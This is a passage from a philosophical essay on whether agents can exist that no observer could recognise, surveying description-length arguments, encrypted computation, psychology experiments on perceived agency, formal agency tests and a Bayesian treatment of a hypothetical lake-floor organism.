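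Saving bits is not enough for agency, though. We can predict how a ray of light bends as it enters water by supposing that it wants to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. This description is much shorter than a list of points along the ray, but the law of refraction is about as short and doesn't mention a goal. So we should compare a description that mentions a goal with the shortest one that doesn't.

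Armstrong and Mindermann's result complicates this comparison. We could turn the 150-bit description into an indifferent planner that produces the same 1,000 choices and has no reward. The new description would be only slightly longer, because it would use the goal and the route-finder as steps in its own calculation. Someone defending the test can reply that the goal is still there under another name. If every short description of the behaviour has one part that specifies a destination and another that searches for a way to it, calling the whole thing "indifferent" doesn't remove the goal. This is a reasonable reply, but it works only if we can identify those parts in an unfamiliar program.

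### Why the language matters

As with plus and quus, which description is shortest depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an extreme case, in which the single symbol 0 stands for one's favourite combination of planner and reward. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest description differs by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be arbitrarily long, depending on the languages.

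Suppose that aliens need 2,000 bits to define our language in theirs, and that they have no shorter way to describe the goal and the planner. Their description of the 1,000 choices takes 2,150 bits, which is longer than the list itself, so they see no sign of a goal. If the thing goes on to make a million choices with the same goal and planner, the list grows to a million bits while the aliens' description stays at 2,150, so they save almost as much as we do.

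Speakers of any two languages will agree that there is a saving if the record is long enough. But for any given record, somebody could invent a language that reverses the result. The choice of language therefore belongs in the reference frame, along with the boundary and the choice of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it needs only short programs for a few basic operations, such as finding the action with the highest reward. They acknowledge that deciding what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. This problem matters most for agents that do very little before they disappear, because we never get a longer record of them.

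### A robot under encryption

Even when everybody agrees on a language, nobody may be able to find the short description. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting them first, shows how this could happen. A toy version works for addition. To hide 3 and 4, you add a secret 50 to each and give somebody 53 and 54. They return the sum, 107, and you subtract 50 twice to get 7. Fully homomorphic encryption does the same for any computation and is far more secure. Cryptographers generally believe that some versions could resist even quantum computers, though nobody has proved it.

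Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, builds an argument about consciousness on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A digital computer running the right program could be conscious.
2. It would still be conscious if somebody encrypted the computation and kept the key beside it, because anyone could decrypt the results and find the same thoughts.
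3. Moving the key further away makes no difference.
4. Destroying the key once it is far away makes no difference either, because nothing that happens there affects the computer.
5. So a computation could be conscious even though nobody could discover this in a feasible time, however much they knew about the computer's present physical state.

Many philosophers would reject the first step. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of the same encryption to argue that no algorithm could reproduce a particular person's experience. But the argument also works without consciousness. In a comment on the post, Adele Lopez suggests using a simulated robot that senses and reasons about a simulated environment instead.

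Suppose that Lopez's robot searches a maze for a charging point and takes another route if a wall blocks the first. Anybody with the decryption key can watch it. If somebody then destroys the key, the computer carries on exactly as before, and the robot would still change its route if a wall appeared. If the robot was an agent when we could watch it, it is hard to see why it would stop being one when we no longer can. Someone may deny that a simulated robot ever acts, but that objection applies whether or not the simulation is encrypted.

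Without the key, the robot and its maze look like random bits. An observer can't tell what the robot senses or does, or even whether it has come back to the same corner. If the key has 256 bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try.

Decrypting the computer's record differs from labelling the states of a rock because the key is short. Given a million random bits from a rock, we can always construct a million-bit key that turns them into a record of a robot in a maze, but all the information about the robot would be in the key. A 256-bit key is much too short to hold that information. If it turns a million bits into a record of a robot finding its way to a charging point, the robot must have been in the computation.

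Taylor concludes that mind exceeds physics, in the sense that some minds know things nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts. One commenter objects that nobody could efficiently work out a rainbow's appearance from the state of every particle in the air either, yet we don't take rainbows to exceed physics. Scylla doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs only an agent that no outside observer with feasible resources could find.

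The encrypted robot is a better example for her than the hyperplastic agent, because it has a definite goal and meets a criterion of agency that we could apply if we had the key. But some possible observers could still recognise it as an agent. Somebody with unlimited time could try every key, and a second robot in the same maze could watch the first one looking for the charging point, without needing a key.

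## How well people and formal tests recognise unfamiliar agents

No outside observer with realistic resources could recognise the encrypted robot as an agent, but people also make mistakes in much easier cases. They may take something for an agent when it isn't one (a false alarm) or fail to notice an agent that is there (a miss). Scylla's case depends on misses. False alarms matter more to Charybdis, because if people often see agents where there are none, being taken for an agent is not enough to make something one.

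To count errors of either kind, a researcher has to know which things really are agents, and that is the question in dispute. Psychologists avoid this problem by using objects that hardly anybody would call agents, such as pieces of cardboard. They also program one shape to pursue another, so they know which shape is the pursuer whichever account of agency is correct.

### Cardboard characters

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They cut the figures out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 female undergraduates and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the figures as living beings, mostly people, though two described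 birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting and a woman trying to get away from one of them. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

In two further experiments, Heider and Simmel told subjects to treat the figures as people or asked what kind of person each figure was. The results therefore reveal less about spontaneous recognition, but they show how much viewers agree. Of 36 women, 35 described the large triangle with a word such as "aggressive" or "bad-tempered". Another 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him.

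Someone who writes a story about a triangle need not believe that it acts, since people talk about cartoon mice in the same way. Heider and Simmel use words such as "fight" and "chases" to describe their film because they think a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Dennett would expect this if talk of aims captures a pattern in the movements. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers have continued to use the original film, so much of the later evidence may depend on how Heider and Simmel moved their three cardboard shapes.

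The viewers also weren't entirely wrong. There were real purposes behind the triangles' movements, but they belonged to the filmmakers, who had arranged the movements as a sequence of scenes.

### A furry object that answers back

Infants respond to some of the same cues. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow*, tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most of them with a furry brown object about the size of a dog. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others. With some infants it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved, while with others it beeped and flashed just as much but independently of what they did. Another group faced an adult stranger who replied and winked.

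After a minute, the object or the stranger turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. The researchers counted each infant's looks in that direction and subtracted its looks in the other direction. An infant who looked around at random would score zero on average. The table covers the 80 infants whose results the researchers kept.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
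| A person who reacted | 15 | 1.62 |
| Object with a face that reacted | 13 | 1.54 |
| Object with no face that reacted | 20 | 1.35 |
| Object with a face that did not react | 13 | 1.18 |
| Object with no face that did not react | 19 | −0.46 |

The infants followed the turn in every case except the last, where the score did not differ reliably from zero. Beier and Carey (2013) restate the proposed explanation that either a face or a timely reaction can be enough evidence that a new thing directs its attention somewhere. Both would then be evidence of agency rather than criteria for it, since nobody thinks that acting consists in having a face.

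Johnson and colleagues admit that their results don't settle what infants understand. An infant might look where a reactive object turns without attributing a mind to it. In a separate study they mention, adults saw the same object under similar conditions. The adults explained its turning by what it wanted or was looking at in the same three cases in which infants followed the object. In the fourth case, nearly all the adults described a brown thing that made noise and turned.

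Like the triangles, the object was a false alarm, because experimenters behind a curtain controlled it. The infants detected real responsiveness but were wrong about where it came from. The experiment also suggests that people might miss an agent that responds slowly. Johnson and colleagues counted a reaction only if it came within a second, so a faceless being that took an hour to answer might have done no better than the last object in the table.

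### Moving at the wrong speed

How fast something moves also affects how much mind people see in it. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) asked 240 people to rate animals, plants and a rock for speed and for whether they appeared to have a mind. On a scale from 0 to 115, humans averaged 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and the rock 6. People attributed more mind to things whose speed they judged closer to that of humans. The animals' brain weights did not explain the ratings.

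Familiar animals differ in much more than speed, so the later studies varied speed while keeping other things the same:

- Sixty-three students watched films of robots, toy figures and a simple animation. They attributed most mind when the film ran at roughly human speed, and less when it ran slower or several times faster.
- Forty-nine students watched pedestrians walking at about 0.7, 1.35 or 2 metres per second. They gave the highest ratings to those who walked at the middle speed, which is normal for a city of that size.
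- Ninety-four students watched a purple blob ooze down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the cartoon people behind it were slower, equally fast or faster. The blob seemed to have most mind when the people kept pace with it.

The blob study rules out some simpler explanations, such as that viewers can't follow very fast films or get bored by slow ones. But speed relative to the cartoon people explained only about 4% of the variation in the ratings, and the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) suggests that people may simply think better of those who move at an average speed, and so credit them with good qualities in general, though this is more plausible for pedestrians than for sunflowers.

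People may give something a lower rating and still recognise it as an agent. Someone who thinks the blob rather stupid, for example, may still think that it is eating a car. Plants, if they are agents at all, are closer to being agents that people fail to recognise. Morewedge and colleagues note that plants turn towards light in a way that serves them, but so slowly that few people would see a mind at work. They suggest that the same plants might seem to want the sun in a time-lapse film.

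They also suggest that the bias exists because working out what an animal wants is useful if we can still respond to it, but less useful if the animal is too fast to avoid or so slow that we can easily get out of its way. If this is right, people are best at recognising agents of the kind our ancestors had to deal with, and we have no reason to expect them to be as good at recognising other kinds.

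### Wolves that nobody notices

The clearest cases of people failing to recognise an agent come from experiments on chasing. *The psychophysics of chasing* (Gao, Newman and Scholl, 2009) reports experiments in which people watched moving shapes, one of which, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". Yale Scientific describes two tasks from this research. In one, people identify the wolf and the sheep. In the other, they control the sheep and try to avoid the wolf for a fixed time. Both tasks have right answers, so the researchers don't have to rely on what people say they see.

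An important cue is chasing subtlety, Gao and colleagues' term for the largest angle by which the wolf may depart from a straight line to the sheep. When the angle is zero, the chase soon becomes obvious. Larger angles make it harder to see, although the wolf may still be making good progress. Suppose that the sheep stands still at a distance and the wolf's headings are spread evenly over the permitted range. If the maximum angle is θ radians, the wolf approaches at an average of (sin θ)/θ of its full speed, which is 95% for a limit of 30 degrees, 83% for 60 degrees and 64% for 90 degrees.

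Interruptions can also hide a chase. In the *Chasing vs. Stalking* experiments, the wolf repeatedly broke off its pursuit, and so did the other shapes around it. People could still avoid the wolf fairly well if it stopped or jiggled on the spot during the breaks. They did much worse only if it moved at random for long stretches. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that people don't spot a chase at a glance. Each additional object slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as the search for objects of the same colour.

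People in these experiments knew what they were looking for, on a small screen, and still missed it. Even if the wolf, which is only a short program, is no more an agent than the cardboard triangles, a real animal that approached in the same roundabout way would presumably be just as hard to pick out. Few philosophers apart from Davidson's followers would deny that such an animal was acting.

### The slime mould in the maze

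Some organisms are hard to recognise as agents because observers don't know what to look for. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single yellow cell with many nuclei and no brain or nerves. It can spread over a rotting log at about a centimetre an hour. Although it is easy to see, someone watching it on a log would not guess that it could find its way through a maze.

In 2000, the Japanese biologist Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues reported letting a slime mould fill a small maze and then putting food at two points. Over several hours it withdrew from the dead ends and usually kept a thick tube along the shortest route between the food sources. In 2008, Nakagaki's group reported exposing slime moulds to three spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals. The organisms slowed down each time. When the researchers then left the air warm and moist, many slowed down again at about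 the time the next cold spell would have come.

These experiments don't prove that the slime mould is an agent. Nakagaki and others later reproduced the maze result with a mathematical model in which tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the rest wither. The shortest route carries the most fluid, so it survives. A process can have a mechanism and still be an action, or nothing a bacterium or a human does would be one. So the model doesn't show that the slime mould finds the route only in the way rainwater finds a drain.

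The researchers extended what people can recognise by turning the slime mould's behaviour into a task that people understand and recording it for long enough to see the result. They had to guess correctly what the slime mould seeks and avoids. They would have learned very little if they had put pebbles in the maze instead of food. We wouldn't know how to design such a test for a being whose aims we couldn't guess.

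### Measuring how far something steers the outcome

Formal tests don't have to use cues such as faces and speed, so they might detect agents that people miss. But each test depends on some assumption about the agents it is meant to detect.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and counts how many are at least as good as the actual outcome. If all the outcomes are equally likely by chance, the result in bits is

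log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

For example, suppose the branches along a stream could lie in 1,048,576 ways, and only 1,024 of those hold back the water at least as well as the arrangement a walker finds. The measure gives log₂(1,048,576 / 1,024), or 10 bits, and the walker might reasonably suspect that a beaver arranged the branches.

However, the walker has to assume that whatever moved the branches preferred a deep pond. If she assumes it wanted the water to flow freely, nearly every arrangement is at least as good as the actual one, and the measure gives almost zero. She could also invent a preference for exactly the arrangement she found, just as one can invent a reward that fits whatever a person does, and get the maximum of 20 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky accepts only preferences that shorten the whole description.

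The measure works for agents that succeed at something the observer knows how to rank. It misses a prisoner who pushes at a locked door all day, because the door stays shut. It can also produce false positives. Water collecting at the lowest point of a valley scores highly if the observer ranks lower positions as better. Natural selection also scores highly for producing eyes and wings, although most people wouldn't call it an agent.

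### Predicting the result but not the steps

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes another sign of agency in *Vingean Agency* (2022). The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict beings smarter than oneself. In Demski's example, Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't work out what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Similarly, a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can be almost certain who will win.

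Vingean agency is useful for recognising beings that we could never follow in detail. Roden argues that nobody could predict the inner changes of a hyperplastic agent, but we could still recognise one this way if somebody could identify a result that those changes reliably produced. Bob also doesn't have to work out Alice's beliefs, because he assumes they are at least as good as his own.

But Bob must know something about Alice's goals. If he didn't know the rules of chess, he couldn't predict that she would win and might not notice when she did. Demski also accepts that something isn't an agent in this sense for an observer who can predict its every step, since that observer doesn't need the goal to predict the result. A frog would then not be a Vingean agent for a biologist who completely understood its nervous system, though it might still be one for a fly. Humans wouldn't be Vingean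 agents for Nozick's Martians. So predictable results reached by unpredictable steps are better treated as evidence of agency than as a criterion for it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, develop a test that does not require the observer to know the goal beforehand. They treat a "device" as something best described by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" as something best described by what it is trying to achieve. The test asks how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

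*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a set of possible agents, and *D* is its probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a shape moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. These two inputs can combine in 24 ways, and each combination can lead to any of four moves, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible devices even without random errors. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

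| What the shape did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Made for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
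| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

Each one-unit difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the trip to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The random walk favours a device much more weakly, giving it a probability of 92%. The test can also count an incompetent shape as an agent, as it does with the one that took 66 steps.

The shape that changed its mind shows how much the verdict depends on what one assumes about agents. The cost of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents can switch goals, though switches become less likely over time. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the cost rises to 92.1 and the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. The behaviour and the list of possible goals are the same in both cases. An investigator who assumed that agents never change their goals would be extremely confident that the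 shape was a device, and probably wrong. A hyperplastic being that kept replacing its goals could mislead even the more flexible model.

The test also requires somebody to identify the system, its inputs and its outputs, and to list the goals it might have. The list of four would miss a shape's goal of staying equally far from all four balloons. In theory, the list could include every goal that a computer program can specify, but nobody could carry out the full calculation. Any agent could then also be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed length to its description, which would limit how strongly the evidence could ever favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss ways to weaken this effect by also counting a program's running time. They regard the final probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

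### Systems that change their own rules

*Agents and Devices* infers agency from behaviour alone. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that this is a mistake, because systems with very different mechanisms can behave in the same way. They propose looking at how a system processes its input, and distinguish three classes:

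- Class I systems react immediately and have no memory. A simple thermostat is an example.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so their response depends on past inputs too, but the rule that produces it stays the same.
- Class III systems also change the rule as a result of their own activity.

In the simplest Class III system, the input *I* at time *t* produces a response *R*, apart from random noise ε, according to a rule *T* that a further process *G* then updates:

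- *R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*<sub>*t*</sub>] + ε<sub>*t*</sub>
- *T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Kagan and colleagues claim that every agent belongs to Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent. They illustrate the classes with computer simulations. The thermostat keeps switching between the same two responses when given a regularly repeating signal. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, responds according to recent history but settles into a fixed cycle. When they add a mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity, the cycle slowly drifts, which they take as a sign that the rule itself is changing.

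The boundary between Classes II and III is unclear because it depends on what we count as a system's internal state. The ordinary memristor's response changes as its resistance changes, but it stays in Class II because the equations governing its resistance don't change. The adaptive memristor's equations don't change either, and only contain a few more quantities that vary. If we count these quantities as part of its internal state, as we do with the ordinary memristor's resistance, the adaptive memristor also belongs to Class II. *Discovering Agents* had a similar problem with "mechanism" variables. The problem is especially awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be a property of the system itself and therefore reject the idea that it depends on a reference frame.

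Even with a clear boundary, a necessary condition can only rule things out. It might stop people from mistaking thermostats for agents, but it can't help them identify an agent they have missed. It could even lead researchers to miss an agent if they observed it too briefly. Kagan and colleagues could see the drift within 50 seconds of simulated time, but a being that revised its rules once a century would seem to belong to Class II for several human generations.

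The formal tests also disagree about particular systems. Orseau and colleagues say it is very tempting to describe part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an agent, even when that part only reacts to the position on the board. "It wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its internal settings. But after training, that part applies a fixed rule, so it doesn't seem to reach Class III. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on *Discovering Agents*, so that definition would probably also exclude a player that could no longer adapt. Someone who used only one of these tests could easily mistake its limitations for facts about agency.

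### Agents that every test would miss

There may also be no single thing for the tests to detect. *We are confused about agency*, a post about AI safety research, compares agency to biological life. Living things share features such as evolution and genes but work by many different mechanisms, and the post suggests the same is true of agents. A commenter replies that the limitations of the standard theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, point to a much better theory that nobody has found yet. Such a theory might lead to a test that covers many more agents. If the post is right, we will probably need several tests, and each new kind of agent may require another.

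Scylla could argue that people have overlooked so many agents that there must be more to find. This is a good reason to expect agents that we don't yet recognise, but it doesn't support her stronger claim. We know of past misses only because somebody later found what others had overlooked, so a list of them could never include an agent that nobody can find. Charybdis can't use the list to show that every agent can be found, since it would look the same if the world were full of agents that can't be.

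Collecting things that fail every test would not help Scylla either. The test assigned a 92% probability to the random walk on the grid being a device. An agent whose purposes left no trace in its movements would get much the same result as a shape moving at random.

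## How each answer would judge an unfamiliar system

Imagine a tangle of fine mineral threads on the floor of a deep lake. It is about as wide as a football pitch, and old survey photographs show it has been there for at least a century. The threads keep dissolving and growing back in new arrangements, so no part of it is more than a few months old. It has no fixed boundary, because the threads thin out into the mud, and each survey has recorded a different edge. Researchers have warmed it, cooled it, shone lights on it and broken pieces off. It changes every time, but they have found nothing it seeks or avoids.

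No such tangle exists, as far as anyone knows. For each main view, the table gives the verdict that follows from it, what could change that verdict, and the mistake its holders are most likely to make.

| What makes something an agent | Verdict on the tangle so far | What would change the verdict | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden nature that agents share (Scylla, using Putnam) | open | finding out what familiar agents share, and whether the tangle has it | taking a bare possibility seriously |
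| Beliefs and desires, which require language (Davidson) | not an agent | translating signals that pass along the threads | missing agents that don't talk |
| Being predictable as a rational agent (Dennett) | not an agent | a guess about its aims that predicts what it does next | missing an agent whose aims nobody guesses |
| Giving and asking for reasons (Brandom) | second-class agent at best | parts of the tangle holding one another to commitments | dismissing infants and animals |
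| Our practice of calling things agents (quietism) | none yet | a decision to extend the practice | being unable to say that everyone is wrong |
| Using its surroundings to keep going (Roden's earlier account) | agent, if it rebuilds itself this way | finding that something else rebuilds the threads | counting candle flames |
| Adjusting its dealings with its surroundings to maintain its own processes (Barandiaran and colleagues) | undecided | seeing it restore conditions that its growth depends on | missing agents that act at their own expense |
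| Adapting if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | undecided | changing what the threads do to the water, over many trials | missing agents with fixed responses |
| Meeting the conditions in a chosen reference frame (Abel and colleagues) | agent in some frames | a principle for choosing frames | counting rocks |

Davidson, Dennett and Brandom all support some version of the Charybdis position. On this position, the researchers' failure to recognise the tangle as an agent does not prove that it isn't one, because somebody may yet recognise it. The evidence that it isn't an agent gets stronger as more people try and fail with better methods.

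Suppose the researchers divert a warm current that used to run through the tangle. Over two years, the threads grow into a ridge that turns the current back. The researchers divert it another way, and the tangle grows a different ridge that also turns it back. For Dennett, the tangle would now qualify, because we could predict the next ridge by assuming that the tangle aims to keep the current. If the threads need warm water to grow, the tangle would also meet Barandiaran and colleagues' most important condition. Kenton and colleagues would want to test whether the tangle eventually stops building ridges if the current returns regardless of what the tangle does. Followers of Davidson would still object that the tangle shows no sign of language, and followers of Brandom would object that it shows no sign of having reasons.

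Once the ridges appear, Scylla can't use the tangle as an example of an agent that nobody can recognise. Her best example is the tangle before they appeared, when nobody had seen any evidence that it was an agent.

### What it costs to have no criteria

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out the price of that position. It is simplest when stated in odds:

odds after an observation = odds before × *P*(observation, if the tangle is an agent) / *P*(observation, if it is not)

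The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives the tangle a 20% chance of being an agent, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks an agent is six times as likely as a non-agent to produce the ridges. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

If no observation is more likely from an agent than from a non-agent, then none is less likely either, because the probabilities of all the possible observations add up to 1 on each hypothesis. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4 however long the researchers watch. Someone who started at 90% would also stay there, and would never have a reason to move closer to the researchers' view, or they to theirs.

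Scylla can object that people often have evidence without a criterion. Doctors could diagnose measles from the rash long before anyone knew about the virus. But they learned how reliable a sign the rash was from clear cases of measles, and the clear cases of agency are people and animals. The researchers can use this kind of evidence to find out whether the tangle is the sort of agent that shows the familiar signs, but not whether it is the sort that lacks them.

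Suppose the researchers study the tangle for years and find no goal they can read. They think this result is unlikely if the tangle is a readable agent, but just as likely if it is an unreadable agent as if it is no agent at all.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the study | Chance of finding no readable goal | Probability after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable agent | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Unreadable agent | 10% | 90% | 11.0% |
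| Not an agent | 80% | 90% | 88.3% |

The study has almost ruled out a readable agent, as it should. But an unreadable agent is still one-eighth as probable as no agent, just as it was before the study. Further studies of the same kind can bring the total probability of agency down from 20% towards 1 in 9, or about 11%, but never below that. This limit depends entirely on the probabilities the researchers started with.

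### When one mistake is worse than the other

People sometimes have to act before they know whether something is an agent. Suppose that a company wants to dredge the lake for minerals, which would destroy the tangle. Suppose also that destroying the tangle if it is an agent would be nine times as bad as giving up the mine to protect it if it isn't.

Let *p* be the probability that the tangle is an agent. Treating it as a non-agent has an expected loss of 9*p*, and treating it as an agent has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The company should therefore treat it as an agent if 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means if *p* is above 0.1. This is a sensible precaution because it protects the tangle even if it is probably not an agent. If wrongly treating it as a non-agent were 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold would fall to 0.01.

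But using the threshold requires a probability to compare with it, and that probability depends on the starting figures. With the figures in the table, it can never fall below 11%, so the company should leave the tangle alone whatever the researchers find. If the starting figures had been 5% for an unreadable agent and 85% for no agent, the same study would have left a total of about 6%, and the company should dredge. Nothing anyone has observed favours one set of starting figures over the other.

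If the possibilities are treated as equally probable, the probability that the system is an agent depends on how they are divided. It is 1/2 if they are "agent" and "not an agent", but 1/21, which is below the threshold, if the second is divided into twenty kinds of chemical process. Counting how many similar things have turned out to be agents would be better, but people would need to be able to tell which of those things are agents. Somebody might honestly say only that the probability lies between 1% and 50%. The threshold lies in that range, so this estimate doesn't favour either decision.

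Treating a wrongful denial of agency as a more serious mistake doesn't solve the problem. If the mistake is serious enough, the company would have to protect the tangle even at a very low probability that it is an agent, but the same reasoning would require protecting the mud around it and every pebble on the shore. And if the tangle is an unreadable agent, nobody knows what would be good for it. Leaving it alone could be bad for it, since it may have been trying for a century to get rid of the current.

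### Finding out by making one

Roden's final position offers no probability, because he has given up criteria altogether. He thinks we can learn something substantial about posthumans only by "making posthumans, becoming posthuman". *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*, a conversation between Konior and Roden, opens with a similar line from Roden's work, that we have no privileged access to the space of such beings "prior to making it".

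This means that people deciding whether to create posthumans could find out what posthumans would be like only by creating them, which would be too late to guide the decision. Roden adds that the beings who later judge the decision may not share the standards of those who made it, and that there is no neutral way to settle in advance whose judgement should count. He calls this an ethical impasse.

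People do make some decisions like this. For example, nobody fully knows what having a child is like beforehand. But prospective parents can ask other parents, who still speak the same language and care about many of the same things, whereas Roden's posthumans might offer no such help.

The tangle already exists, so the nearest equivalent would be to grow a second one or join the first. Engineers who grew one would know exactly how they had made it, but if it is as hard to interpret from its structure as Roden thinks a hyperplastic agent would be, they could know where every thread was and still not know whether it was an agent. Alternatively, a volunteer might let the threads grow into her nervous system. If she came back and described what the tangle was trying to do, it would be recognisable through ordinary testimony. If nobody could understand her afterwards, the people on the shore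 would have learned very little.

Roden compares his approach with the work of the French philosophers Jacques Derrida and François Laruelle. Derrida argued that a word's meaning depends partly on decisions that people have yet to make. For example, later court rulings on a constitutional right to privacy draw on earlier ones, but no existing rule dictates them. Laruelle goes further and gives up trying to describe reality in general. He treats philosophy as material to work with, like art or politics, and denies that it has special access to the world. Roden finds Laruelle the closer comparison, because Derrida still writes about meaning and experience, which posthumans might not have in any form we know. He calls the analogy tentative. One of his models for it is a hashtag, presumably because a hashtag has no definition and gets its content from what people post under it.

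A critic could fairly say that this abandons the question of whether the tangle is an agent. Roden answers that people will find out by producing something, but he gives no way to tell afterwards whether they have got it right. He could reply that he never promised one, and that admitting an impasse is more honest than inventing a criterion. That is a good reason to reject bad criteria, but "make one and see" helps only people who have some idea what to look for, even if they expect to revise that idea.

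### Criteria that people expect to revise

Scientists who look for life on other planets have a similar problem, because they don't know how different it might be from life on Earth. The philosopher Carol Cleland told her university, CU Boulder (2024), that defining life is impossible and that researchers should instead use "tentative" criteria to look for anomalies. All known life seems to descend from a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example to generalise from. Agency is similar, since everything that most people agree is an agent shares that ancestry.

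CU Boulder quotes her as saying "Definitions blind you," and one of her examples is a definition of life that would exclude mules because they are sterile. A blind spot can last for decades. Astronomers expected to find only stars and comets beyond Saturn. For ninety years before 1781, those who saw Uranus recorded it as a star, and when William Herschel noticed that it was the wrong shape for a star, he announced that it was a comet.

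Researchers can use a tentative criterion to choose what to examine more closely, without treating it as a test that settles whether something is alive, and they can drop it when they learn more. For example, some bacteria make tiny, very pure magnetite crystals, so when researchers found similar crystals in a meteorite from Mars, it was reasonable to investigate whether microbes had made them. Other researchers later reported producing such crystals without organisms, which made the crystals alone weaker evidence of life.

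Cleland's best example of an anomaly comes from the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. One experiment added radioactively labelled nutrients to Martian soil. The soil gave off labelled gas, as it would if microbes were eating the nutrients, but soil that had first been heated to 160°C did not. However, a second dose of nutrients produced no more gas, and about 30% of the gas already released disappeared. The two scientists in charge concluded that they had found life, but most of their colleagues attributed the results to an unknown chemical, partly because another instrument had detected no organic molecules, though that instrument could have missed a million microbes in a gram of soil. Cleland thinks both sides were too quick to classify a result that fitted neither life nor ordinary chemistry, and that researchers should have pursued both explanations equally seriously.

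Researchers could treat the tangle in the same way. Their tentative criteria might include whether a system lasts a long time while replacing its parts, repairs damage, restores conditions after a disturbance, and changes its behaviour when the effects of that behaviour change. The original tangle meets the first criterion, but nobody has found a goal or a boundary. It is an anomaly because nobody can explain it as a merely chemical process either. A candle flame also replaces its parts, but it isn't puzzling, so it doesn't deserve the same attention. The researchers would then design tests specifically for the tangle, such as speeding up ten years of film or diverting the current.

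This approach also makes better use of the costs, because they can help show whether to study the tangle first. Suppose a study could settle whether the tangle is an agent. Without it, the company can at best choose the smaller of the two expected costs, 9*p* and 1 − *p*. For any probability between 2% and 80%, that is at least 0.18, so a study that cost 0.15 would be worth doing throughout that range. People who can't agree whether to protect the tangle may therefore still agree to study it first. A real study would settle less and so be worth less, and a study that couldn't distinguish agents from anything else would be worth nothing.

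Tentative criteria also have limits. Cleland assumes that life is a natural category, like water, so people can discover that they were wrong about what it is. If agency is a family resemblance, or depends on our interests, research might reveal how the tangle works and still leave people to decide whether to call it an agent. Searching with tentative criteria also picks out only things that resemble agents in some respect. An agent with no such resemblance would look like ordinary mud, so nobody would think to study it.

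### When a thing stays unreadable

The researchers may try everything and still not understand the tangle at all. Murray Shanahan, of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, asked the parallel question about consciousness in his 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica". In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he describes the intuition he wanted to dispel, that something could be so unlike us that we could never know, even in principle, whether it was conscious.

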